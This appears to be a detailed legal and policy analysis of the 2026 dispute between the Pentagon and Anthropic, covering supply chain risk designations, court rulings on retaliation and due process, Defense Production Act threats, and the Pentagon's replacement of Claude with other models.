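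Henderson also warned that the government could designate any company that enforced contractual limits it disliked, even if the limits were lawful and the company applied them in good faith. Such a company would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had intended this in a law meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

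Henderson's reading fits the specific words in the definition better than the majority's, but it leaves some risks uncovered. Suppose a supplier openly designed its software to shut down whenever the military used it in a particular country. A commander might urgently need to get rid of that software, yet the supplier would have deceived nobody. Under her interpretation, the Pentagon could still stop buying the product and write a ban into its contracts with other companies, but it could not use Section 4713.

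### An ordinary supplier with a licence limit

Henderson's warning is easier to judge with a more ordinary product. Suppose an American company sells the Pentagon software for planning supply convoys. The licence covers 500 users, and the software blocks anyone else from logging in. During a war, a military command wants to add 2,000 people immediately and asks the company to remove the limit. The company refuses but offers to sell more licences.

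On the majority's reading, this company appears to meet the definition of a supply chain risk. It is a "person", and its software is information technology. By programming the limit, it designed the software to deny some people its use. It doesn't matter that the company was only trying to get paid. The National Law Review article gives similar examples, such as an online service that can cut off customers who do not pay, or an app whose developer can send updates.

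Katsas's reasoning allows a narrower interpretation. According to the Associated Press report, he wrote that the Pentagon feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". The licence clearly did not authorise 2,500 users, so a later court might decide that the company was delivering what it had sold. But that interpretation would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, since Anthropic's two restrictions were also in its contract. The word "deems" also gives considerable weight to the Pentagon's own view of what it bought.

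The findings that Section 4713 requires should protect the company more than the definition does. Officials would have to explain why a limit they could see in the contract was a significant risk, and why excluding the company was necessary to protect national security. Buying another 2,000 licences would clearly be a less intrusive measure. If the Pentagon claimed that no such measure was available, even a deferential court would probably reject the finding. Notifying Congress would also force officials to defend a decision that might look absurd.

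The protection is weaker when the supplier will not sell what the Pentagon wants at any price. Suppose the company's licence forbids using the software to plan deportations, and the software rejects such requests. Buying more licences would not help. The Pentagon could replace the software or negotiate, but a court that followed the September ruling might let it exclude the company instead. If the government claimed urgency, the company might not get a hearing until after its exclusion, and a court might treat any procedural mistakes as harmless.

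The statute's definition of supply chain risk does little to separate suppliers the Pentagon trusts from those it does not, as OpenAI's contract shows. On the majority's reading, the control that OpenAI says it keeps over its model's training and filters would seem to create a supply chain risk too. The Pentagon may have good reasons to trust OpenAI more, but they would have to come from the company's behaviour or its contract.

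CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision has widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. CCIA represents computer and communications companies and supported Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral. But lawyers advising contractors interpret the ruling similarly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies may be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

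### The arguments over a rehearing

In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full court to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's report describes four arguments:

- The majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".
- Hegseth bypassed the notice and response that the statute requires.
- The ruling conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions on due process.
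- The majority ignored "straightforward evidence" that the designation was retaliation for speech about AI safety.

The first argument is the best suited to a full-court rehearing because it affects companies that have no connection with AI. The licence example suggests that "every government contractor" exaggerates how many companies agencies could easily exclude, but the phrase is much closer to the truth as a description of who could meet the definition.

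The second argument also matters to other suppliers, because agencies will have less reason to follow required steps if courts regularly treat missed ones as harmless. The due process argument would carry particular weight with the full court if the conflict with earlier decisions is real. The retaliation argument depends more on the facts of this dispute, so it would probably be the least useful to other companies.

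According to Foretek, the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. That is reasonable if the ruling depends on the unusual way developers train AI models to refuse tasks, but harder to accept if "manipulate" covers any supplier that arranges how its product works.

The rules on judicial review also strengthen the case for a rehearing. Appeals courts can often put off interpreting a difficult statute until other courts have considered it, and the Supreme Court can resolve disagreements between them. Since only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under Section 4713, no other appeals court will be able to disagree with the September ruling.

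Outside groups have also taken sides. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) lists former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians among those urging the full court to hear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes an opposing filing by a Trump-aligned think tank, which cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Those statements may show that advanced AI is dangerous, but they are weak evidence on whether a company that openly limits its model has manipulated it.

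## Penalties that go beyond ending a contract

Anthropic and the government agree that the Pentagon may stop using Claude and buy from a supplier that accepts all lawful uses. Judge Lin noted this at the start of her 26 March ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She had to decide whether the government had broken the law by doing more than changing supplier. She declined to rule on whether the military or the company should judge what an AI model can safely do, calling that a public policy question.

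### What the other measures added

If the Pentagon had only ended its July 2025 agreement, Anthropic would have lost that income but could still have sold Claude to civilian agencies and defence contractors. The measures of February and March went further:

- Trump's order cost Anthropic its civilian government customers and barred it from winning them back. Lin's example was the National Endowment for the Arts, which could not have used Claude to design its website.
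- Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened Anthropic's sales to any private company that also worked for the military.
- The Section 3252 designation shut Anthropic out of other companies' work on national security systems. It also marked Anthropic as a potential adversary, a label the government had never given an American company.
- The Section 4713 designation also kept Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, under a statute that covers a wider range of technology.

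The government barely defended the ban on contractors. At a hearing on 24 March, its lawyer agreed that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors over unrelated dealings with Anthropic. When Lin asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." But the government would not agree to an order blocking the ban. Lin later held that contractors had good reason to take the ban seriously, because the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly not hiring companies that ignored it.

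*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, also mentions export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly put on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted on 30 June. Neither lawsuit covers these controls, and they may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute.

### Who counts as a risk under Section 3252

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces and operating weapons. The risk it defines is that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of such adversaries.

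Section 3252, like Section 4713, requires the defence secretary to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. But it does not require advance notice to the supplier. Lin thought Congress probably left this out because it expected most targets to be foreign adversaries, who have no due process rights.

Michael argued in his March memorandum that Anthropic met the definition because its terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin rejected this argument in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

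The government also argued that a company this hostile in public might commit sabotage if it lost the dispute over its terms. Lin found nothing to support that inference, even after giving the Pentagon as much deference as she could. If distrust were enough, she wrote, the secretary could designate any supplier who seemed arrogant or difficult, and the requirement that exclusion be "necessary" would mean very little.

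As with Section 4713, the Pentagon could act before any sabotage occurred, but it needed some reason to expect it. Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not allow, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

### The retaliation claim

To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same steps even without the speech, but under the precedents Lin applied, showing that it could have taken them was not enough.

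The government argued that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because Anthropic's statements concerned a contract. Lin disagreed, citing two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), the court recognised that contract negotiations with a government can raise matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by targeting an organisation's business relationships. Lin concluded that Amodei's essay, interview and public statement were protected speech about the limits on government use of AI.

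The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage people from speaking. As evidence of motive, Lin relied on the announcements, in which Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" the day after Amodei's public statement. She also cited Michael's memorandum, in which he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

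The memorandum is probably Anthropic's best evidence, because it gives the Pentagon's own explanation of why it thought the risk had grown. Lin read press criticism as the main reason, but Michael gives four: the contract terms, the supposed demand for an approval role, the company's conduct in the press, and its questioning of an operation. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that speech was a substantial motive, but weaker evidence that it was the main one. Anthropic needed to prove only that speech was a substantial motive, so the result depended on whether the government could show that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

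The government claimed that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the terms without saying anything in public. Lin found three main problems with this:

- The Pentagon had used Claude under the two restrictions for about two years without treating them as a security risk.
- Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.
- Michael went on negotiating while Hegseth threatened and then announced the penalties, which suggested to Lin that officials wanted to punish the public criticism and might still have signed a contract afterwards.

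Hegseth's ultimatum fits the government's account better than this evidence does. On 24 February he told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses or face designation, and there is no record that he asked it to stop talking to the press. Amodei's statement two days later was both a public criticism and a refusal of the terms, so the timing alone doesn't show which Hegseth was reacting to. The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence for Anthropic, because its refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why the Treasury had to stop as well.

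Roger Parloff, who covered the July hearing for the legal site Lawfare, reported that both sides agreed Lin could decide the case on the written record. So Lin relied on documents to infer what Hegseth wanted and did not hear him questioned.

The government also asked for the greater latitude officials have when acting as an employer or customer. In those cases, courts use a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which balances the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that the test did not apply because a customer has no power to stop other companies from dealing with each other. She added that the government would have lost under *Pickering* too, because it had no evidence that such broad measures were needed to protect national security.

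At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin wrote that, under settled precedent, it would. For suppliers, this means that even ordinary non-renewal can be illegal if the government does it to silence someone.

### Notice before the penalty

The government can usually criticise a company without giving it a hearing. But if it damages a company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, the Fifth Amendment generally entitles the company to notice and a chance to respond. Lin found that the government had done both to Anthropic, by labelling it an adversary and taking away its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as others.

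Lin relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided on 18 August 2026. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company answer before labelling it this way, unless the government can show a specific need to act sooner. She saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently.

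A hearing could have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that the company had access to deployed models. Lin also found no emergency that justified skipping the hearing. The Pentagon decided when to install a new model, so its worries about later versions were not urgent. It also could not claim that secrecy had prevented a hearing, since it filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

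### Why Lin called the designation arbitrary

Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found nothing in the record showing that anyone had considered one. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters without the explanation that Section 3252 requires. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. He said that a 2025 reorganisation had given his office this job for AI. Lin replied that the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

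The government called these errors harmless. Lin applied a test under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. Hegseth was committed to his decision, but Lin thought he might have changed his mind if he had known more.

Courts can also set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if its explanation contradicts the evidence or appears to hide the real reason. The timing suggested to Lin that the Pentagon was hiding its real reason. Hegseth announced the outcome on a Friday, Michael dated his risk assessment the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that an official may want a particular result before an agency begins its review, but the agency in that case took six weeks to consider the matter, while the Pentagon took two working days.

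The Pentagon's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it had no access to deployed models, he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. A department may correct a technical mistake, but this claim had been central to its case for an immediate exclusion.

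### Anthropic's losses and the remedy

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's powers. The company had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. So her ruling does not settle whether a president may order every agency to stop buying from a company for a reason unrelated to its speech.

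MeriTalk reports that Lin ruled against eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury, that had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. On that claim, she ruled for NASA, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the health, commerce and veterans affairs departments because the record did not show that their steps were final. Anthropic accepted that it had no evidence against a few other defendants, including the National Endowment for the Arts.

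Lin's March injunction took effect after a week's delay, which gave the government a chance to appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). In August she decided to cancel the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's announcement, declare the measures unlawful and permanently forbid agencies to carry them out. She left the wording to a separate order. She refused to pause the permanent injunction for seven days because the government had complied with the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

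Lin also refused to send the designation back to the Pentagon for a better explanation and leave it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit had taken that approach in *Hesai*, where it found only procedural errors, but Lin found that the Pentagon had also misapplied the statute.

The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, so the deadline probably passed in late October or soon after. Whether it appealed is unconfirmed. Any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for the government in another retaliation case in 2026, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The hostile remarks in that case were in talking points issued alongside an executive order. Lin treated that case as different because Trump and Hegseth had put their attacks on Anthropic in the measures themselves.

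### Where the two courts disagree

The D.C. Circuit could uphold one designation without rejecting Lin's ruling on the other because it did not read Section 4713 as requiring a bad motive. According to the law firm Steptoe's note *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court did not dispute Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive.

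The two designations also differ in practice. The government's lawyer told Lin that the Section 3252 designation would still allow a contractor to use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The contract clause that enforces the Section 4713 designation appears to forbid this. Lin's ruling therefore protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors' commercial divisions, but does little for its work on Pentagon contracts.

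The courts also had somewhat different evidence. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing the Pentagon's June decision, which the department made after receiving Anthropic's response. According to Steptoe, its judges resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Lin deferred to the Pentagon on security matters but not on the meaning of the First Amendment.

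None of this explains why the two courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. In April the D.C. Circuit judges called Anthropic's refusal "the impetus for the determination", in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, and in September the majority held that Hegseth had not acted because of the company's speech. Lin held that speech was a substantial motive and that the government had not shown it would have acted without that speech. Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March in the same dispute, so it is very hard to see how both courts could be right about his reasons.

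The D.C. Circuit and Lin drew opposite conclusions from the fact that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after it criticised them. The D.C. Circuit thought that officials who wanted to punish the company's speech would have stopped negotiating. Lin thought the continued talks showed that officials could accept its contract position and were punishing it for going public. Either is possible, partly because different officials were involved. Michael may have wanted a deal while Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company.

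The D.C. Circuit's explanation fits the ultimatum better than Lin's does, but Lin's is the better fit for the wider measures. If Hegseth had both motives, the outcome depends largely on what each side has to prove. Lin required the government to show that it would have designated Anthropic without the public criticism, which is difficult to prove on this evidence.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin also differed over the missing hearing. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic could respond after the exclusion and that an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin disagreed on both points, relying mostly on the D.C. Circuit's own earlier decisions. The difference may be partly because Hegseth had invoked Section 4713's procedure for urgent cases. But only five weeks before its ruling, the D.C. Circuit had refused in *Hesai* to assume that a hearing would have made no difference.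 This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that the September ruling conflicts with precedent.

### What the measures cost

Most figures for Anthropic's losses are its own estimates. Before the dispute, it had projected several hundred million dollars of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, and billions within five years. It told the court that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated the loss to its total 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no figures of its own, so Lin treated the forecast as unrebutted. But a company seeking an injunction has an incentive to predict large losses, and nobody can test the forecast because Lin blocked most of the measures within a month.

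Some of the immediate effects are better documented. Government records show agencies cancelling access to Claude within hours of Trump's post. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic reported that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts and that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had been delayed. Delayed deals may still go ahead, so that figure overstates the money the company had lost.

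Other companies were affected too. Small software developers told Lin that they did not know whether they could still use open-source code that Claude might have partly written. Trade associations reported cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and members that had to rebuild products they sold to the government. The associations were also unsure whether a cloud company could offer Claude to purely commercial customers and still work for the Pentagon.

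Anthropic as a whole kept growing. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude alongside the caution among contractors, so the publicity may even have helped it with consumers. The government cited this growth as proof that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. However, the Section 4713 designation remained in force throughout, so the growth is some evidence that this designation did not cripple Anthropic on its own. It cannot show what the full ban on contractors would have done.

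### Whether a refusal should bring a penalty

Critics argue that the measures were out of proportion to the problem. If the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a task in combat, it could have removed Claude from combat systems. Stopping the Treasury from using it would not have made any soldier safer. Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors are hard to defend against this argument, and the government's own lawyer made little effort to defend the ban.

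Critics also worry about free debate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) with the libertarian Cato Institute, an industry group and two free speech organisations. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) calls the designation an "obvious act of illegal and unconstitutional retribution". In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage the people who understand the technology best from professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

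These briefs show that people were afraid, but they contain less evidence that anyone stopped speaking. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind still publicly criticised his employer's Pentagon deal in April, after Anthropic was designated. But he was one researcher, and companies have more to lose. An executive who decides not to publish an essay about military AI leaves no record for a court to find, so the effect on debate could be much larger than it appears.

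A penalty could also change what future suppliers offer. In an October brief to the D.C. Circuit, 17 former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also warned that the Pentagon might lose access to advanced models such as Mythos (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

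Some developers might respond by dropping their limits, which is presumably what the Pentagon wants, while others might avoid defence work. By May at least seven other companies had signed agreements for classified networks, so the designation did not cause a general retreat from defence work. It is hard to tell how many accepted the Pentagon's terms out of fear, because the contracts were also worth a lot of money.

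The government's best legal argument is that refusing a contract term is conduct. If announcing a refusal made it protected speech, any supplier could protect itself from the consequences by issuing a press release first. Lin's test partly deals with this problem, because the government can still win by showing that it would have responded the same way to a silent refusal. This would be easier to show if officials kept complaints about a company's politics out of their announcements and risk assessments.

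The government also has a practical argument about contractors, who can build a supplier's model into military systems even after the Pentagon stops buying it directly. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer quoted by the Washington Examiner, said the fear was that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software". Even without manipulation, a commander might not know that a planning tool depended on Claude until it refused a request.

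Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned subcontractors in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with them. A contractor generally may not give a subcontract worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the standard version of Claude. The Pentagon may therefore have needed something beyond the ordinary rules to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

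This argument supports excluding Claude from systems the military relies on, and perhaps from all work under Pentagon contracts, but not banning a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic. If a boot manufacturer uses Claude in its payroll software, for example, that cannot bring Claude into a targeting system.

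## Forcing a supplier to deliver, or replacing it

Excluding Anthropic barred Claude from the Pentagon's work, but it could not give the department a version of Claude without the two restrictions. In his February ultimatum, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get one, but he never issued an order. Instead, the Pentagon spent more than seven months moving its work to other companies' models, while still using Claude in a war.

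### What a priority order can require

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the Act's main powers to compel companies. The Biden administration had used a different part of the Act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. That makes it hard to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but reporting is a much smaller burden than supplying a product on the government's terms.

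Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities", as the government did in the Korean War when it rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) generally requires a company to accept a rated order, meaning a defence order with legal priority, and to fill it even if other customers must wait. The company cannot charge more or set different terms than it would for a comparable order. It has 10 or 15 working days to reply, depending on the rating, though the government can demand an answer within six hours when responding to some emergencies. For an AI company, a rated order might mean serving the Pentagon first when computing capacity is short. Rozenshtein considers this power well established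 but irrelevant to the dispute, because the Pentagon was not waiting behind other customers for Claude.

A company can reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued both grounds. The government might have replied that "terms of sale" covers matters such as price and delivery, not what the customer does with the product. In any case, the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

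### Claude without its usual terms

Rozenshtein thinks the government most likely wanted to remove the contractual restrictions on Claude without changing the model itself. The Associated Press similarly described the threat as a way for the military to use Anthropic's products even if the company did not approve.

Hegseth never had to defend an order in court, so Rozenshtein sets out the arguments each side would probably have made. The government would have argued that it was asking for the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. Anthropic would have argued that its restrictions were part of the service, and that Claude without them was a product it did not offer to anyone.

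This matters because it is unclear whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not normally sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security believe it can. Baker, quoted by Rozenshtein, objects that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". FEMA itself tells contractors they must accept a rated order if they normally sell the product and can meet the delivery terms, which seems closer to Baker's view.

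The statute's wording partly supports each side. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (2018), the president can require "any person he finds to be capable" of doing the work to accept an order, and a company may be capable of making something it has never sold. But he can do so only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power to decide whose order comes first.

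The government probably had the better argument, which was that unrestricted Claude was not a new product. Judge Lin later described the military usage policy as a purely contractual limit, and the copy of Claude on a classified network would have been identical with or without it. That the policy didn't change the model helped Anthropic answer the claim that it could sabotage Claude, but it would have weakened the company's position in a case about the Defense Production Act.

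The government could also have relied on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, told him that neither side had "a slam dunk".

However, presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits. The power also fits a shortage better than a dispute over permission. If the government takes copper for tanks, car factories get less of it, but letting the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance does not reduce the supply for anyone else. The current regulation, in eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* (2026), forbids a company from responding to an order with terms that differ from its earlier ones.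 Anthropic's restrictions were among its earlier terms, so the government would have needed to remove them in the order itself.

A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would have been less of an obstacle here because Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy.

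The need for an order was also unclear. In April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. Title I does not require the president to prove an emergency, but a judge might be less willing to read the Act broadly for a use not yet known to exist.

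### Making the company retrain its model

An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have pointed out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this as permission to order retraining.

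He compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it wanted. The Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger basis, since Congress wrote it to compel companies. Still, judges might hesitate to make a company build something it fundamentally opposes.

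Ordering a developer to retrain its model also raises a First Amendment question. If the developer's choices about what the model should refuse are expression, an order to reverse them could force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The argument would be weaker against an order that changed only the contract.

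The legal power to order a retraining would not guarantee a good model. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to do the work but could not use that power to make its engineers stay. Those who stayed would be building a military model under threat of prosecution. Michael later worried that Anthropic might hide its own judgments in a new version of Claude, and forcing the company to retrain it would have given him more reason to worry.

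Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, called the threat probably "the most expansive act of government AI regulation in United States history". They assumed the government wanted Anthropic to redesign the model's safety features. Their description is less convincing if Hegseth wanted only to change the contract. He also never carried out the threat.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That support mattered because the Act was due to expire in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was still using the Act in October to fund fuel production, but it is unconfirmed whether Congress has renewed the powers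 in Title I.

An order would almost certainly have ended up in court, as the procurement lawyer Franklin Turner predicted in McCarter & English's *Can the Pentagon force an AI company to loosen its guardrails?*. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because disobeying can be a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. It is hard to say who would have won. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) were confident in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic would defeat the supply chain risk designation, but the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two that Hegseth issued. Judges who deferred to him on what counts as manipulation might also have deferred to the president on what the national defence requires.

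### Too important to lose and too risky to keep

The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, argued that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other because one would treat Anthropic as essential and the other would treat it as dangerous. Rozenshtein made the same objection.

The two claims can both be true. A military that depends on a single foreign factory for a part might also fear that the factory's owner would cut it off, and it would sensibly keep buying while it looked for another source. The six-month phase-out looks a little like this, because the Pentagon kept using Claude until it had a replacement.

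But the government would need evidence for both claims, and Hegseth gave no sign in his ultimatum that he had evidence of a security risk. The Pentagon was willing to put an unrestricted Claude into more of its systems if Anthropic agreed that week. The threats make more sense as ways to pressure the company than as two assessments of the same product. Baker observes that a power like the Defense Production Act can sometimes get results without anyone invoking it, though the threat did not work on Anthropic.

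### How long it took to remove Claude

The Pentagon started from a weak position. Claude was reportedly the "only frontier AI model on the Department's classified systems", according to an Anthropic statement that the Congressional Research Service (2026) quoted in March. Hegseth announced the phase-out on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The removal order in early March allowed 180 days, so the deadline fell at the start of September.

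The department missed it. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move. He also claimed, in comments reported by Vincent, that all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago".

On 5 October, about five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon said in reply to questions from the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon gave the same statement to MeriTalk, which reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

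Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and military operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. If Claude was still running in Maven in late September, Michael's account was wrong. But the BBC does not clearly place it there that week. Its sources were mostly contractors and former officials, who may not have known the current state of every system and may have been describing how Maven worked earlier in the year. Michael had an interest in making the change look quick and easy.

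The delay is partly due to the kind of work involved. Analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also relied on the system when writing one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that AI models are "not just plug and play" once a system depends on them. A new model may need different instructions and make different mistakes, so staff have to test it on each task before trusting it.

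These seven months are a rough measure of Anthropic's bargaining power. When the talks broke down, the Pentagon apparently had no other frontier model ready for its classified work and was about to go to war. Anthropic could have withheld technical help until it got its terms, but it offered to help with the transition. It also could not switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon already had. Hegseth could therefore reject its terms before he had a replacement. This would have been much riskier if Claude had been running on Anthropic's own servers.

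It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said the change had "been great" and that staff on Maven found Grok "way faster" than either Claude or ChatGPT. A former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI's models. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But this is weak evidence about the models themselves, because it compares a full commercial product with GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build AI agents or use a model in their inboxes.

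### The interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun deploying it. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Anthropic announced Mythos only in April, so the claim can apply to that model for only part of the dispute.

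Interest in Mythos suggests that a government can replace a supplier for most tasks and still need it for one. Several companies sell models that can summarise an intelligence report, and the Pentagon can choose among them. Fewer companies may have one that can find serious software flaws before an attacker does. If one developer has a clear lead in that work, a government that refuses to deal with it may leave flaws unfixed for someone else to find.

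The agencies may have preferred Mythos to the alternatives, so this does not prove that they had none. They could also use it for cyber defence without giving way on surveillance or autonomous warfare, because neither restriction prohibits finding flaws in the government's own software. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the October statement should mean that the NSA has also stopped using Mythos, but this is unconfirmed.

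Meanwhile, the White House was becoming friendlier towards Anthropic. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's announcement and publicly called him "great" and "fantastic". The government therefore remained interested in Anthropic even though the phase-out ended the Pentagon's reliance on Claude.

### Using several suppliers

Michael told reporters that, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with a worse tool. He now wants several models available at once, and by May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.

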